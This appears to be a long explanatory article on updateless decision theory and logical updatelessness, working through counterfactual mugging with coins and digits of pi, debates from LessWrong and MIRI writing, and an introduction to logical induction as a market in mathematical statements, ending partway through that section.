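# Logical updatelessness: can a reasoner that is still learning mathematics choose as if it had not yet learned it?

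## Updateless choice and uncertainty about mathematics

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In most versions, the agent first updates its beliefs based on what it has observed, then takes the action that looks best given those beliefs. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the website LessWrong in 2009, drops the first step. An updateless agent works out which policy looked best before it had observed anything, and follows that policy even when it now knows that doing so will leave it worse off.

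Logical updatelessness extends updateless choice from observations to mathematics. A reasoner with limited time keeps learning mathematical facts by calculation, much as it learns facts about the world by observation. Logical updatelessness proposes that the reasoner should sometimes choose as if it had not yet done the calculation. Researchers still disagree about whether an agent can do this and whether it should want to.

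### A wager on a coin

The usual example goes back to a post by Vladimir Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor (Omega, in most tellings) is honest and can work out what an agent would do in any situation. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 1,000, provided the agent would have handed over the 100 on heads. The agent first hears of all this when the coin has already landed heads. Should it pay? (Nesov's prize was 10,000 dollars and his predictor asked on tails, but nothing turns on either detail.)

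Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. The offer comes only once, so paying earns no useful reputation. The coin is deterministic, so there are practically no parallel branches of the universe in which a copy of the agent collects the prize. And the agent had no chance to commit itself to paying beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit money to a third party if it refused.

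Two terms help here. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe or compute. The *prior* is the set of probabilities from which an updateless agent judges its policies, in this case the probabilities it held before the toss. The wager leaves two policies to compare:

| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected value before the toss |
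|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | +1,000 | 450 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has an expected value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450, so before the toss, paying is the better policy. If the coin lands heads, an agent that revises its beliefs gives heads a probability of 1. It no longer counts the 1,000, so it compares losing 100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. Such an agent is *updateful*, meaning that it chooses the action that is best by its present beliefs. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and acts on it even after learning more, so it pays.

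Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it predicts any agent's choice correctly with probability p. The policy of paying is then worth 500p − 50, and the policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − p), because a refuser still collects the reward when the predictor wrongly expects payment. Paying is better when p exceeds 0.55, which is not much better than guessing.

A footnote to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes one way an updateful agent might still pay. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent asked to pay cannot be sure that it is the real one. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight, and the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, paying is again worth 450. But if the predictor studies the agent's code without running it, there is no second agent, and the updateful agent again refuses.

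A more awkward reply appeared in the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*. It involves a second predictor, who pays 1,000 to any agent that would have *refused* the first. If the agent meets the second predictor with probability q and the first with probability 1 − q, the policy of paying has an expected value of 450(1 − q) and the policy of refusing has an expected value of 1,000q. Paying is better only if q is below 9/29, or about 0.31, as one commenter calculated using the same ten-to-one stakes. An updateless agent cannot ignore the second predictor just because it has met the first, so it should pay only if its prior made such predictors unlikely enough. The advice to pay therefore depends heavily on the prior, and an agent with a strange prior will act strangely for as long as it uses that prior.

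### The updateless rule

Nesov introduced the puzzle in a post that the online *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009, and Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which it dates to 13 August 2009. The phrase "updateless decision theory" came later. Arbital's short reference entry, *Updateless decision theories*, credits the two men jointly. Some philosophers had anticipated them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) names David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

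Dai treated the agent as an algorithm, S, and the world as a program that calls S at certain points. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a short program. On heads, the program runs S and deducts 100 if S decides to pay. On tails, it runs a routine that examines S and adds the prize if it predicts that S would have paid on heads. What S does on heads therefore matters in both branches. When Dai's agent receives the input "heads", it still considers the tails branch, because it evaluates how each possible output would affect the whole program. It pays if paying makes the prize sufficiently more likely.

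In this first version, the agent chose an *action* for the input it had received. Dai soon found that this could go wrong, and in February 2010 he changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example of the problem. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice between 10 and 20. The agent gets what it picks only if it would have picked the same after the opposite toss; otherwise it gets nothing. It should take 20 either way. But suppose the agent has seen heads, is choosing for heads alone, and thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it would take 20 on tails. If its choice on heads does not change that estimate, taking 20 has an expected value of 5 and taking 10 has an expected value of 7.5, so it takes 10. An agent that compares whole policies takes 20, because "20 on both" is worth 20, "10 on both"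 is worth 10, and the mixed policies are worth nothing.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions out formally. In slightly simpler notation, the revised rule gives each policy π the value

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) × U(h),

where the sum runs over every possible history h of the world, P(h | π) is the prior probability of that history if the agent follows π, and U(h) is its utility, meaning how much the agent values it. The agent finds the policy with the highest value, call it π\*. When an input x arrives, it does whatever π\* prescribes for x. The first step, as McAllister notes, does not depend on the input at all.

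An updateless agent can still gather information and use it. It fixes beforehand how its actions will *depend* on that information. "Carry an umbrella if the forecast is for rain" is a policy, and an agent that adopts it needs to read the forecast. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. The agent has to forecast the colour of each ball before it is drawn, and it scores higher for more accurate probabilities. The best policy, chosen before the first draw, is to announce the share of red among the balls still in the urn, so to an observer the agent appears to be updating. In Dai's sample run the first two balls were red, and the forecast fell from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8. It reached zero once the last red ball had been drawn.

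Why do the two ways of choosing agree about the urn and disagree about the mugging? Suppose that the agent's policy has no effect on what it will observe, and that what happens after an observation o depends only on what the agent does on seeing o. The value of a policy then splits into separate terms, one for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × (expected utility of doing π(o), given o).

The agent can maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately, which means taking the best action according to its updated beliefs, so updating is the best policy in this case. In the mugging, the sum can't be split this way because what the agent would do on heads determines what it receives on tails.

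It can also fail to split when the policy changes how likely an observation is. Soares and Fallenstein, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, give a case of blackmail. A researcher has a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading program 150 million dollars unless the program pays 100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if nearly sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, an updateful program pays, because losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this, and would not have released it against a program whose policy is to refuse.

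Soares and Fallenstein add a general argument. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that updates, since "do whatever looks best given what has been observed" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not true. Policy selection can therefore never do worse, as judged from the prior. However, an agent that has already seen the coin land heads may ask why it should care which policy looks best from the prior.

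### Would the agent choose to stay as it is?

The most common answer appeals to *reflective consistency*, the property of an agent that would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. Suppose an updateful agent is offered the wager an hour before the toss, together with a pill that will make it pay on heads. It calculates that the pill is worth 450 and takes it, which means it chooses to replace its own way of deciding and so is not reflectively consistent. An updateless agent has no use for the pill, because it would pay anyway.

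When an updateful agent would want the pill depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers what the action is evidence of. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an evidential agent would take the pill at any time before it learns how the coin landed, on the usual assumption that it expects its choice to match the prediction. A causal agent would do so only before the predictor has examined it. After that, the agent can no longer affect the prediction, so taking the pill looks like a pure loss.

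An updateful agent that could rewrite its own code would become only partly updateless. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal agent that can do this at some time t. It would turn itself into an agent that does well in wagers that begin after t but still does badly in those that began earlier, because the rewrite fixes its point of view as of t. Someone who had copied its code the day before could therefore keep exploiting it.

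Some people reject the argument that paying is rational because it is the better policy to have. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does so in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a close relative of the updateless theory. He considers an agent who can see into two boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars, and the other holds a million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, since that always yields 1,000 dollars more than taking one. He grants that people who choose this way mostly leave with 1,000 dollars while the others mostly leave with a million, but he thinks the predictor is rewarding irrationality, which does not make it rational. Standard game theory treats threats similarly. If Alice has threatened to punish Bob for stealing, and punishing him will hurt her too, then once he has stolen she should not punish him, however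 useful it would have been to be known as someone who always carries out her threats.

Schwarz's objection has force against the claim that an agent facing the predictor *ought* to pay, but much less against the claim that we should design agents that would pay. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, even though it recommends paying once the blackmail has arrived. The updateless rule is therefore useful to someone deciding what sort of agent to build, or to an agent deciding what to become, whatever "rational" turns out to mean. Dai has grown more doubtful about the approach than many of his readers. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was no longer sure it was on the right track, and that its main achievement may have been to uncover problems few people had noticed.

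### Uncertainty about mathematics

One of those problems is finding P(h | π), the probability of each history if the agent follows a given policy, which the agent needs to apply the rule. In the mugging, this means knowing what the prediction routine will output when it examines the agent's code. The routine and the code fully determine that output, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to a long multiplication, but an agent could have both in front of it and still not know the result. Similarly, the agent knows its own code but cannot already know everything the code will do, since that is what it is trying to work out.

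Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. It gives the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, without explaining how.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematics. Under its rules, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library. Philosophers call this assumption *logical omniscience*. It is false for any reasoner with finite time, though it does little harm when the mathematics is easy and all the uncertainty is about the world.

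Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10^100th digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the answer, and a short program would eventually print it, but nobody has the time to wait. A sensible person who had to bet would give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, and would give "the digit is even" a probability of 1/2. These probabilities are incoherent under a strict application of probability theory, which requires a probability of 1 for one digit and 0 for the other nine. The person is facing *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. Calculation can remove this uncertainty, but more observation of the world cannot unless somebody else has already done the calculation.

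Before the coin toss, heads and tails were both possible, so an agent that goes back to its prior considers two ways the world could have gone. An even digit and an odd digit also both looked possible before the calculation, but one of them never was. A prior that gives each of them 1/2 therefore puts half its probability on situations that contradict themselves. It is much less obvious that an agent should care how it would have fared in those situations than that it should care how it would have fared if the coin had landed tails.

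This problem would not arise for a logically omniscient agent, whose prior would already contain all of mathematics, leaving only observations to be updateless about. A bounded agent instead passes through a series of states, each with more calculation behind it than the last. (Logical induction, the leading formal account of how probabilities should change along the way, dates from 2016.) The updateless rule tells the agent to choose its policy from "the prior" without specifying which of these states that is. In the earliest states, the agent knows so little mathematics that it can hardly tell what any policy would lead to. If it waits, it will judge policies better, but it may also have worked out the very fact on which a predictor's offer depends, which would put it in the same position as the updateful agent after seeing heads. How much it should calculate before committing itself is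 disputed. Nesov had already pointed to the difficulty in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009), where he replaced the coin in his wager with a digit of pi.

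## A wager on a mathematical fact the agent has not computed

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's predictor announces that it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and that the digit is 8. Because 8 is even, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent 1,000, on the same condition as before. The parity of this digit is a *logical coin*, a mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss.

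### The threshold for paying

Suppose the agent has not worked out the digit, and gives probability p to its being odd, which is the parity that brings the reward. The policy of paying is then worth

1,000p − 100(1 − p) = 1,100p − 100,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is better when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent that finds the two parities equally likely has p = ½ and values paying at 450, exactly as it did with the coin.

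The agent settles on ½ because it knows nothing that favours either parity. As Yuan points out, mathematicians have not proved that pi is normal. Normality would imply, among other things, that each of the ten digits turns up equally often in the long run. Even a proof would leave any single digit open, because it would concern only long-run frequencies. The agent would have to put the odds against an odd digit at ten to one before refusing became the better policy, so its estimate can be well off without changing its choice.

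A coin's probability stays at ½ until somebody looks at it, but the agent can calculate the digit whenever it likes. Once it has done so, p falls to 0 and paying is worth −100. An updateful agent therefore pays if it is too slow to have calculated the digit and refuses if it has already calculated it. With a digit of pi, p tends to change all at once, because a half-finished calculation gives hardly any clue to the parity.

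Other mathematical facts can be learned gradually. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (Abram Demski, 2018) considers a wager on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many of the usual shortcuts for testing primes the agent should use before it decides. Suppose the predictor has found that a number close to 10^20 is not prime and asks the agent for 100, but would have paid 1,000 had the number been prime. About one number in 46 of that size is prime, and each small factor the agent rules out raises the probability, which makes it awkward to say how much testing the agent should do first.

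| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.022 | −76 |
| It is odd | 0.043 | −52 |
| 3 does not divide it either | 0.065 | −28 |
| Nor does 5 | 0.081 | −10 |
| Nor does 7 | 0.095 | +5 |
| A complete test: it is not prime | 0 | −100 |

An agent that chose its policy after trying 5 would refuse. If it also tried 7, it would pay, and if it finished the computation, it would refuse again. Demski wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay in the ordinary case, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the problem and acts randomly. He sees no natural line between enough ignorance and too much. Every row of the table is a candidate for the agent's prior.

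If somebody offers the agent an ordinary bet on the parity of the digit, with a choice of sides, it can calculate the digit and win every time. Making its payment depend on parity doesn't help in the mugging, because the predictor asks for money only when the digit is even. "Pay if the digit is odd" then means "never pay", so the agent can only choose whether to pay when asked. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), an account of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore looks for an agent that would calculate the digit when offered the ordinary bet and yet pay the predictor as if it had not calculated it.

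### Could the digit have been odd?

Nesov wanted his wager to undermine the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. The coin in his original wager was deterministic, so given how the world began it could only have landed as it did. On his view, "it could have been tails" and "the digit could have been odd" both describe what the agent did not know. He also suggests treating the *position* of the digit as the random element. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if the predictor had chosen that one, the agent could have won the prize.

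One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an example in which ignorance about mathematics is hard to separate from ignorance about the physical world. An object is locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem doesn't know what the safe holds. Solving it removes both kinds of ignorance at once, and it would be odd to bet on them by different rules.

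The post's own argument for paying supposes that an AI has to write a program, P, that will face the wager later. The AI doesn't have the computing power to find the digit, but P will. P's winnings go to the AI, which decides only whether P pays when asked. With the stakes used here, deciding that P should pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins 1,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of ½ takes that bet, so it writes a program that pays. When asked to pay, P calculates the digit, finds it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4, and pays anyway.

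This argument from reflective consistency requires only that the agent can bet on mathematics and expects to know more mathematics later. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the result as a clash between two judgements that both seem right. A weak agent that cannot find the digit should pay, while a strong agent to which the digit is obvious should refuse. But a weak agent that can write a strong one will write one that pays, so a strong agent that refuses does not do what its maker would have wanted.

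Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent learns that the predictor has calculated the millionth digit of pi, found it odd, and therefore given the agent control of a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples agent now asks for control. It argues that both agents would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit, because a one-half chance of 10^20 is worth ten billion times as much as a one-half chance of 10^10.

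Dai is not sure that the staples agent is right, because he worries about where its reasoning would stop. If the agent should honour the deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, should it also honour the deal it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2? In his more everyday example, two people are building an AI together and want it to serve both their goals. They could fix the weight each person's goals get now, while they know little about what the AI will be able to do, or let the AI settle the weights once it knows more. If the staples agent is right, they might even have to bargain as if they knew less than they do.

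A commenter under Dai's post argued against handing over control. When an agent sees how a coin landed, it learns *where it is* among the possible worlds, and the worlds where the coin landed the other way are still in its plans and keep their value. An agent that calculates a digit learns *which worlds there are*. On this argument, there is no world in which the millionth digit is even, so nothing that happens "there" has any value, and the paperclip agent gives up 10^10 real paperclips for nothing. Someone who thinks this way can consistently hand over control when the predictor tosses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit of pi.

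Dai replied by asking what happens if the predictor explains the arrangement before the agent can calculate the digit, and lets the agent replace itself with one that will later hand over control. The agent estimates that the replacement would enormously increase the expected number of paperclips. It seems that the agent should accept, in which case it is not reflectively consistent. The commenter then changed sides several times and finally admitted to not knowing the right decision, or even how to think about it.

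If an agent once did not know the digit, the program argument is hard to answer, because the agent would then have arranged for its later self to pay. Dai's examples of the first digit and of 1 + 1 = 2 are different. An agent that has always known these facts was never in a position to write a program in ignorance of them, so it has no earlier self that would have committed it to paying. A further case is an agent that knew a fact from the start but whose designers did not. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that such an agent might inherit its prior from its creators, who could not calculate what it can. Whether the agent has any reason to act on its creators' ignorance is then an open question, just as it is for an earlier self's ignorance.

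### Whose ignorance counts?

So far p has come from the agent's own uncertainty. But the predictor chose which fact to use, and it may have known the answer when it chose. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* observes that a random coin toss makes the outcome independent of what the predictor wants, while using a digit of pi does not. A predictor that wants to collect money can look up an even digit before proposing the wager.

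The agent might also be wrong about p even if the predictor is fair. An example in *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* uses a tower of five 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), a number of nearly 20,000 digits. The agent knows that the first digit is 2. The predictor, whose source code the agent can read, calculates this digit and asks for 10 if it is even. If it is odd, the predictor pays 9 to an agent that would have handed over the 10. Since the prize is smaller than the payment, paying is worthwhile only if the probability of an odd digit exceeds 10/19, or about 0.526. If the agent imagines forgetting the answer and assigns each parity a probability of ½, paying has an expected value of −0.50, so it should refuse.

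However, the first digits of numbers like this tend to follow Benford's law, under which low digits are more common than high ones. An odd first digit then has a probability of 60.89% and an even one 39.11%. Paying is worth 0.6089 × 9 − 0.3911 × 10, or about 1.57, so the agent should pay. The post's point is that the agent can get these percentages only by imagining that it does not know the digit and asking what it would believe then. The digit is certainly even in the even case and certainly odd in the imagined odd case, so a full description of what would happen in both cases would not include the probability of either.

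One commenter under the post suggests asking instead why the predictor used that number. If it always uses towers of exponents, Benford's law applies. If it sometimes uses a digit of pi, the agent should give some weight to even odds. With the stakes above, paying remains the better policy as long as the chance that the predictor was using towers is more than about 24%. The agent's uncertainty here is ordinary uncertainty about the predictor's habits, and it does not have to imagine that a number begins with a different digit. Another commenter prefers to stipulate that the agent cares equally about both outcomes, which makes the problem well defined by assuming the weights that were in dispute.

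Demski and one of his readers argued about this in the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*. The reader imagined a predictor that says it would have paid 100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that would give it 1 otherwise. The second prime is 3, and nobody who understands the question doubts it. The reader thought the agent should still work out how the predictor chose that statement and decide using its uncertainty about that process, rather than its own knowledge of primes or some artificial ignorance of them.

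Demski disagreed, arguing that an agent that borrowed the predictor's beliefs would give up reflective consistency and accept some terrible deals. It would give up 10 in the real world for a million in a world it had found wildly improbable from the beginning, merely because the predictor had thought that world likely. He then considered a predictor that simulates a copy of the agent with its beliefs altered so that it thinks the absurd world is likely. The agent might wish that this copy would pay, but he regarded the problem as unfair because hardly any decision procedure does well against someone who can rewrite the agent's beliefs at will.

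The reader conceded the point about the second prime but raised a harder case, in which the predictor searches for complicated *false* statements and promises a reward if the one it finds is true. The agent cannot tell whether any of these statements is true, so it may set p at ½, far above 1/11. It should still refuse, because the search guarantees that it will never receive the reward. Its decision should depend on the probability that a statement is true *given that this predictor chose it*, rather than on its own ignorance of the mathematics.

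Demski responded that the answer depends on how the agent understands the decision problem. If the agent already knows that the wager is on a contradiction, "P and not P", then the predictor is offering it nothing. But suppose the predictor chose this statement by a fair process that picks true statements as often as false ones. The agent might then pay, even though it knows this statement is false, because a policy of paying does well on average over all the statements the process might have picked.

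The 1/11 threshold applies to these cases too. If a share f of the statements that the predictor picks are true, paying is worth an average of 1,000f − 100(1 − f) per wager. Under the fair process, f = ½, so paying is worth 450 on average, even if every statement is trivial to check. If the predictor searches for false statements, f = 0, so paying loses 100 each time. Judging the policy by f seems the most satisfactory way to deal with an actual predictor whose habits the agent partly knows, and it is close to what Nesov did when he treated the position of the digit as random.

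It does change the puzzle, though, because the agent now pays on account of other wagers in which it really would collect, whereas Nesov's predictor appears only once. When a commenter on Dai's post defended paying by appealing to the whole range of predictors one might meet, someone replied that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment. If a single predictor has a single digit built into its code, there is no range to average over, so the agent has to ask who wrote the code and why they chose that digit. If it has no idea, it has only its own uncertainty about the digit to go on, as before.

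### An agent that reasons by proof

Probabilities for mathematical statements are hard to define, so a commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* built a model without them. Each agent in the model reasons by searching for proofs, and the length of the proofs it can find represents how much it can compute.

- The agent can search only short proofs. It looks for proofs of the form "if I do X, I get Y if the digit is even and Z if the digit is odd", and then does whichever X has the largest Y + Z.
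- The predictor can search medium-length proofs. These are long enough to trace everything the agent does, and there is a short proof of that fact. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays out when it finds a medium-length proof of the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays".
- Only a long proof can settle the digit itself.

With the stakes used here, the agent can easily find a short proof that paying brings −100 if the digit is even and +1,000 if it is odd, a total of 900. It would refuse only if it found a proof that refusing brings more, and the only larger total is 0 + 1,000, where the predictor rewards an agent that refuses. The commenter showed that this can't happen:

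1. If the predictor rewards the agent, there is a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even.
2. If the agent refuses, the predictor can trace its reasoning, so there is also a medium-length proof that the agent does not pay.
3. Putting the two together gives a medium-length proof that the digit is not even.
4. But only a long proof can settle the digit, so the agent does not refuse.

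The argument concludes that the agent pays, which would be a success for updatelessness, but its fourth step relies on the digit being hard, a fact that only we know. The agent has no proof of it, and for all the agent can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. In that case the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would be provable about *every* agent, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The predictor would then also reward agents that refuse to pay.

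To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium-length proof settles the digit. That is at least as hard as proving that medium-length proofs never contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction, including that the digit is odd. Short proofs cannot establish that consistency. The agent therefore never finds out what would happen if it refused, and it pays only because paying is the only option it has managed to evaluate. The commenter thought this was the main difficulty with logical coins in general. An agent too weak to work out the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, so it can't rule out that a slightly longer search would find the answer. The commenter doubted that logical induction would help.

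Demski did not see why the difficulty should remain after the change. An agent that uses probabilities can *guess* that a problem is hard. It might rely on cryptography's assumptions that certain calculations are too hard to carry out, or on its own experience with similar problems. If it can't guess, it is right to think that the problem may be easy, and it should allow for the chance that the predictor will solve it.

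Allowing for that chance makes less difference than one might expect. Let q be the probability that the predictor can settle the digit if it is odd, and so rewards refusers too. With even odds on the parity, refusing is worth ½ × 1,000 × q, or 500q. Paying is still worth 450. The agent should pay as long as q is below 0.9, which means that a rough guess about hardness is good enough and a proof is unnecessary. The commenter conceded that Demski might be right, and suggested that the agent spend a short fixed time choosing a successor program by its early beliefs and then run it. (Demski pointed out that those early beliefs could be very poor, a problem for any method that stops a logical inductor early.)

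### When paying is better either way

All these arguments for paying rely on a probability for something that turned out to be false. A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma was meant to avoid this. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* says that its author and another LessWrong user came up with the idea independently; the original version dates from December 2019. The predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for 100 however it lands. It then pays the agent 1,000 (10,000 in the original) if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

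| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +900 | +900 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | +1,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +1,000 | −100 |

An agent might care only about the actual result and treat what it would have done after the opposite result as fixed. On heads, it reasons that handing over 100 will not change the prediction about tails, so it refuses. It refuses on tails for the same reason and always ends up with nothing. An agent that always pays ends up with 900 every time, so paying is better whatever the probability of heads. Demski had earlier called such cases "all-upside" because the agent is better off in its actual situation. The ordinary mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gains go to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in.

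A follow-up in September 2020 replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Because the digit could not have had the opposite parity, the predictor asks what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit was odd. The agent's program produces some output for that input whether or not the input is true. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had already noted that this question has an objective answer, which anyone can find by running the agent's code. This does not settle whether a predictor could coherently imagine that the digit *is* odd. Whatever the digit is, an agent that pays regardless of which parity it is told collects 900, and an agent that never pays collects nothing.

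Some people still refuse to pay. The refined version lowers the price to 1 and replaces the reward with a threat: the predictor does a million dollars' worth of damage if it predicted that the agent would not have paid after the opposite result. One sceptic in the comments under *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the opposite result did not happen, so there is nobody there to punish or to care about. Another commenter replied that the damage happens in the actual world. The predictor has already sealed its prediction in an envelope, so anyone who announces that they would refuse either way should expect it to have foreseen this and to do the damage in the only world the sceptic believes in.

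Switching from a reward to a threat complicates the problem, since many people think one should accept bribes but resist extortion. The author responded by assuming that nobody will ever hear about the agent's choice and that refusing will not discourage the predictor.

Always paying beats never paying, but it does not beat the two mixed policies in every case, so the result is less informative about the original wager than it first appears. Suppose the predictor is using the digit of pi, and the agent's prior gives probability r to an even digit. The policy of paying only on being told "odd" is worth 1,000r − 100(1 − r), which exceeds the 900 from always paying when r is above 10/11. An agent that was nearly sure of the parity would therefore do best to pay only if it heard the parity it considered unlikely. The 1/11 threshold now applies to the probability of that unlikely parity, which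 again raises the question of how much the agent may calculate before it chooses a policy.

An agent can also pay here without caring about outcomes that never happened. The same procedure produces its answers to "even" and to "odd", so if it pays on one, it has good reason to think it would have paid on the other, and that the predictor is about to give it real money. Charging 200 for one parity and 100 for the other would weaken this inference, because the agent would no longer face the same choice in both cases. In the ordinary mugging, the agent can expect no real money once the digit has turned out even. It is therefore consistent to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse Nesov's wager.

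## Why learning mathematics by logical induction leaves no prior to go back to

So far, each example has assumed a probability for an odd digit, such as ½. A real agent needs a method that gives every mathematical statement a probability and improves those probabilities as it calculates. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a method, which could serve as the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai gave his agent but left unexplained. But an updateless agent also needs a prior, one fixed set of probabilities from which to judge its policies. Logical induction produces a new set every day, and none of them serves as that prior.

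### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, between 0 and 1 dollar, and has to buy or sell at that price. The prices are also the reasoner's probabilities, so if a share costs 75 cents on day n, the reasoner that day gives the statement a 75% chance of being true.

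A *deductive process* settles which shares pay. Each day it releases a finite set of statements, and it never withdraws any. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem is eventually released, though one with only long proofs may take a very long time. The reasoner tries to price each share correctly before the deductive process settles it.

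A *trader* is a program that looks at the history of prices each day and decides what to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can therefore run for longer each day, but once n is large, it doesn't have time to search all possible proofs of length n, because their number grows exponentially.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because some statements are about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, so that it is worth a dollar at 49 cents and nothing at 50. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, the reasoner could not set a price at which the trader does neither. If the trader's orders vary continuously, there is such a price somewhere between the prices at which it buys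 and those at which it sells.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's trading. The prices are 90 cents for "1 + 1 = 2", 5 cents for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2", sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture. Together, these trades cost 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars.

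How much the trader has gained depends on which worlds are still *plausible*. A plausible world labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has released. Before the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", the statement is false in some plausible worlds, and in the worst of these the trader is down 6.47 dollars. Afterwards, the trader is up 0.53 dollars if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 1.53 dollars if it is false.

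A trader *exploits* the prices if its worth, across all plausible worlds and all days, has a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the statement on day 100, the trader has risked less than 50 dollars before then. Each share is now worth a dollar, so the trader is 50 dollars ahead on day 100 and 500 dollars ahead on day 1,000, and its gain keeps growing without limit.

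A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and this condition is called the *logical induction criterion*. Such traders may still make some money, but none can make unlimited money at limited risk. The criterion weakens an older standard, under which no bookmaker should be able to devise a set of bets that is sure to win against a rational person. Meeting that standard requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't know can always win.

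Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines many traders into one large trader, adds more each day, and searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. If an efficient program can find a pattern, some trader will eventually bet on it and force the prices to reflect it. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because the algorithm is very slow and its guarantees mostly concern the long run.

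### What the prices learn about pi

A logical inductor can recognise a pattern in a list of theorems long before it sees the proofs. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and take far longer to run on each successive input. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it requires running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n nevertheless approaches one dollar. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was, for instance, 10 cents too low, wait for the proof, collect the 10 cents of profit and repeat the process.

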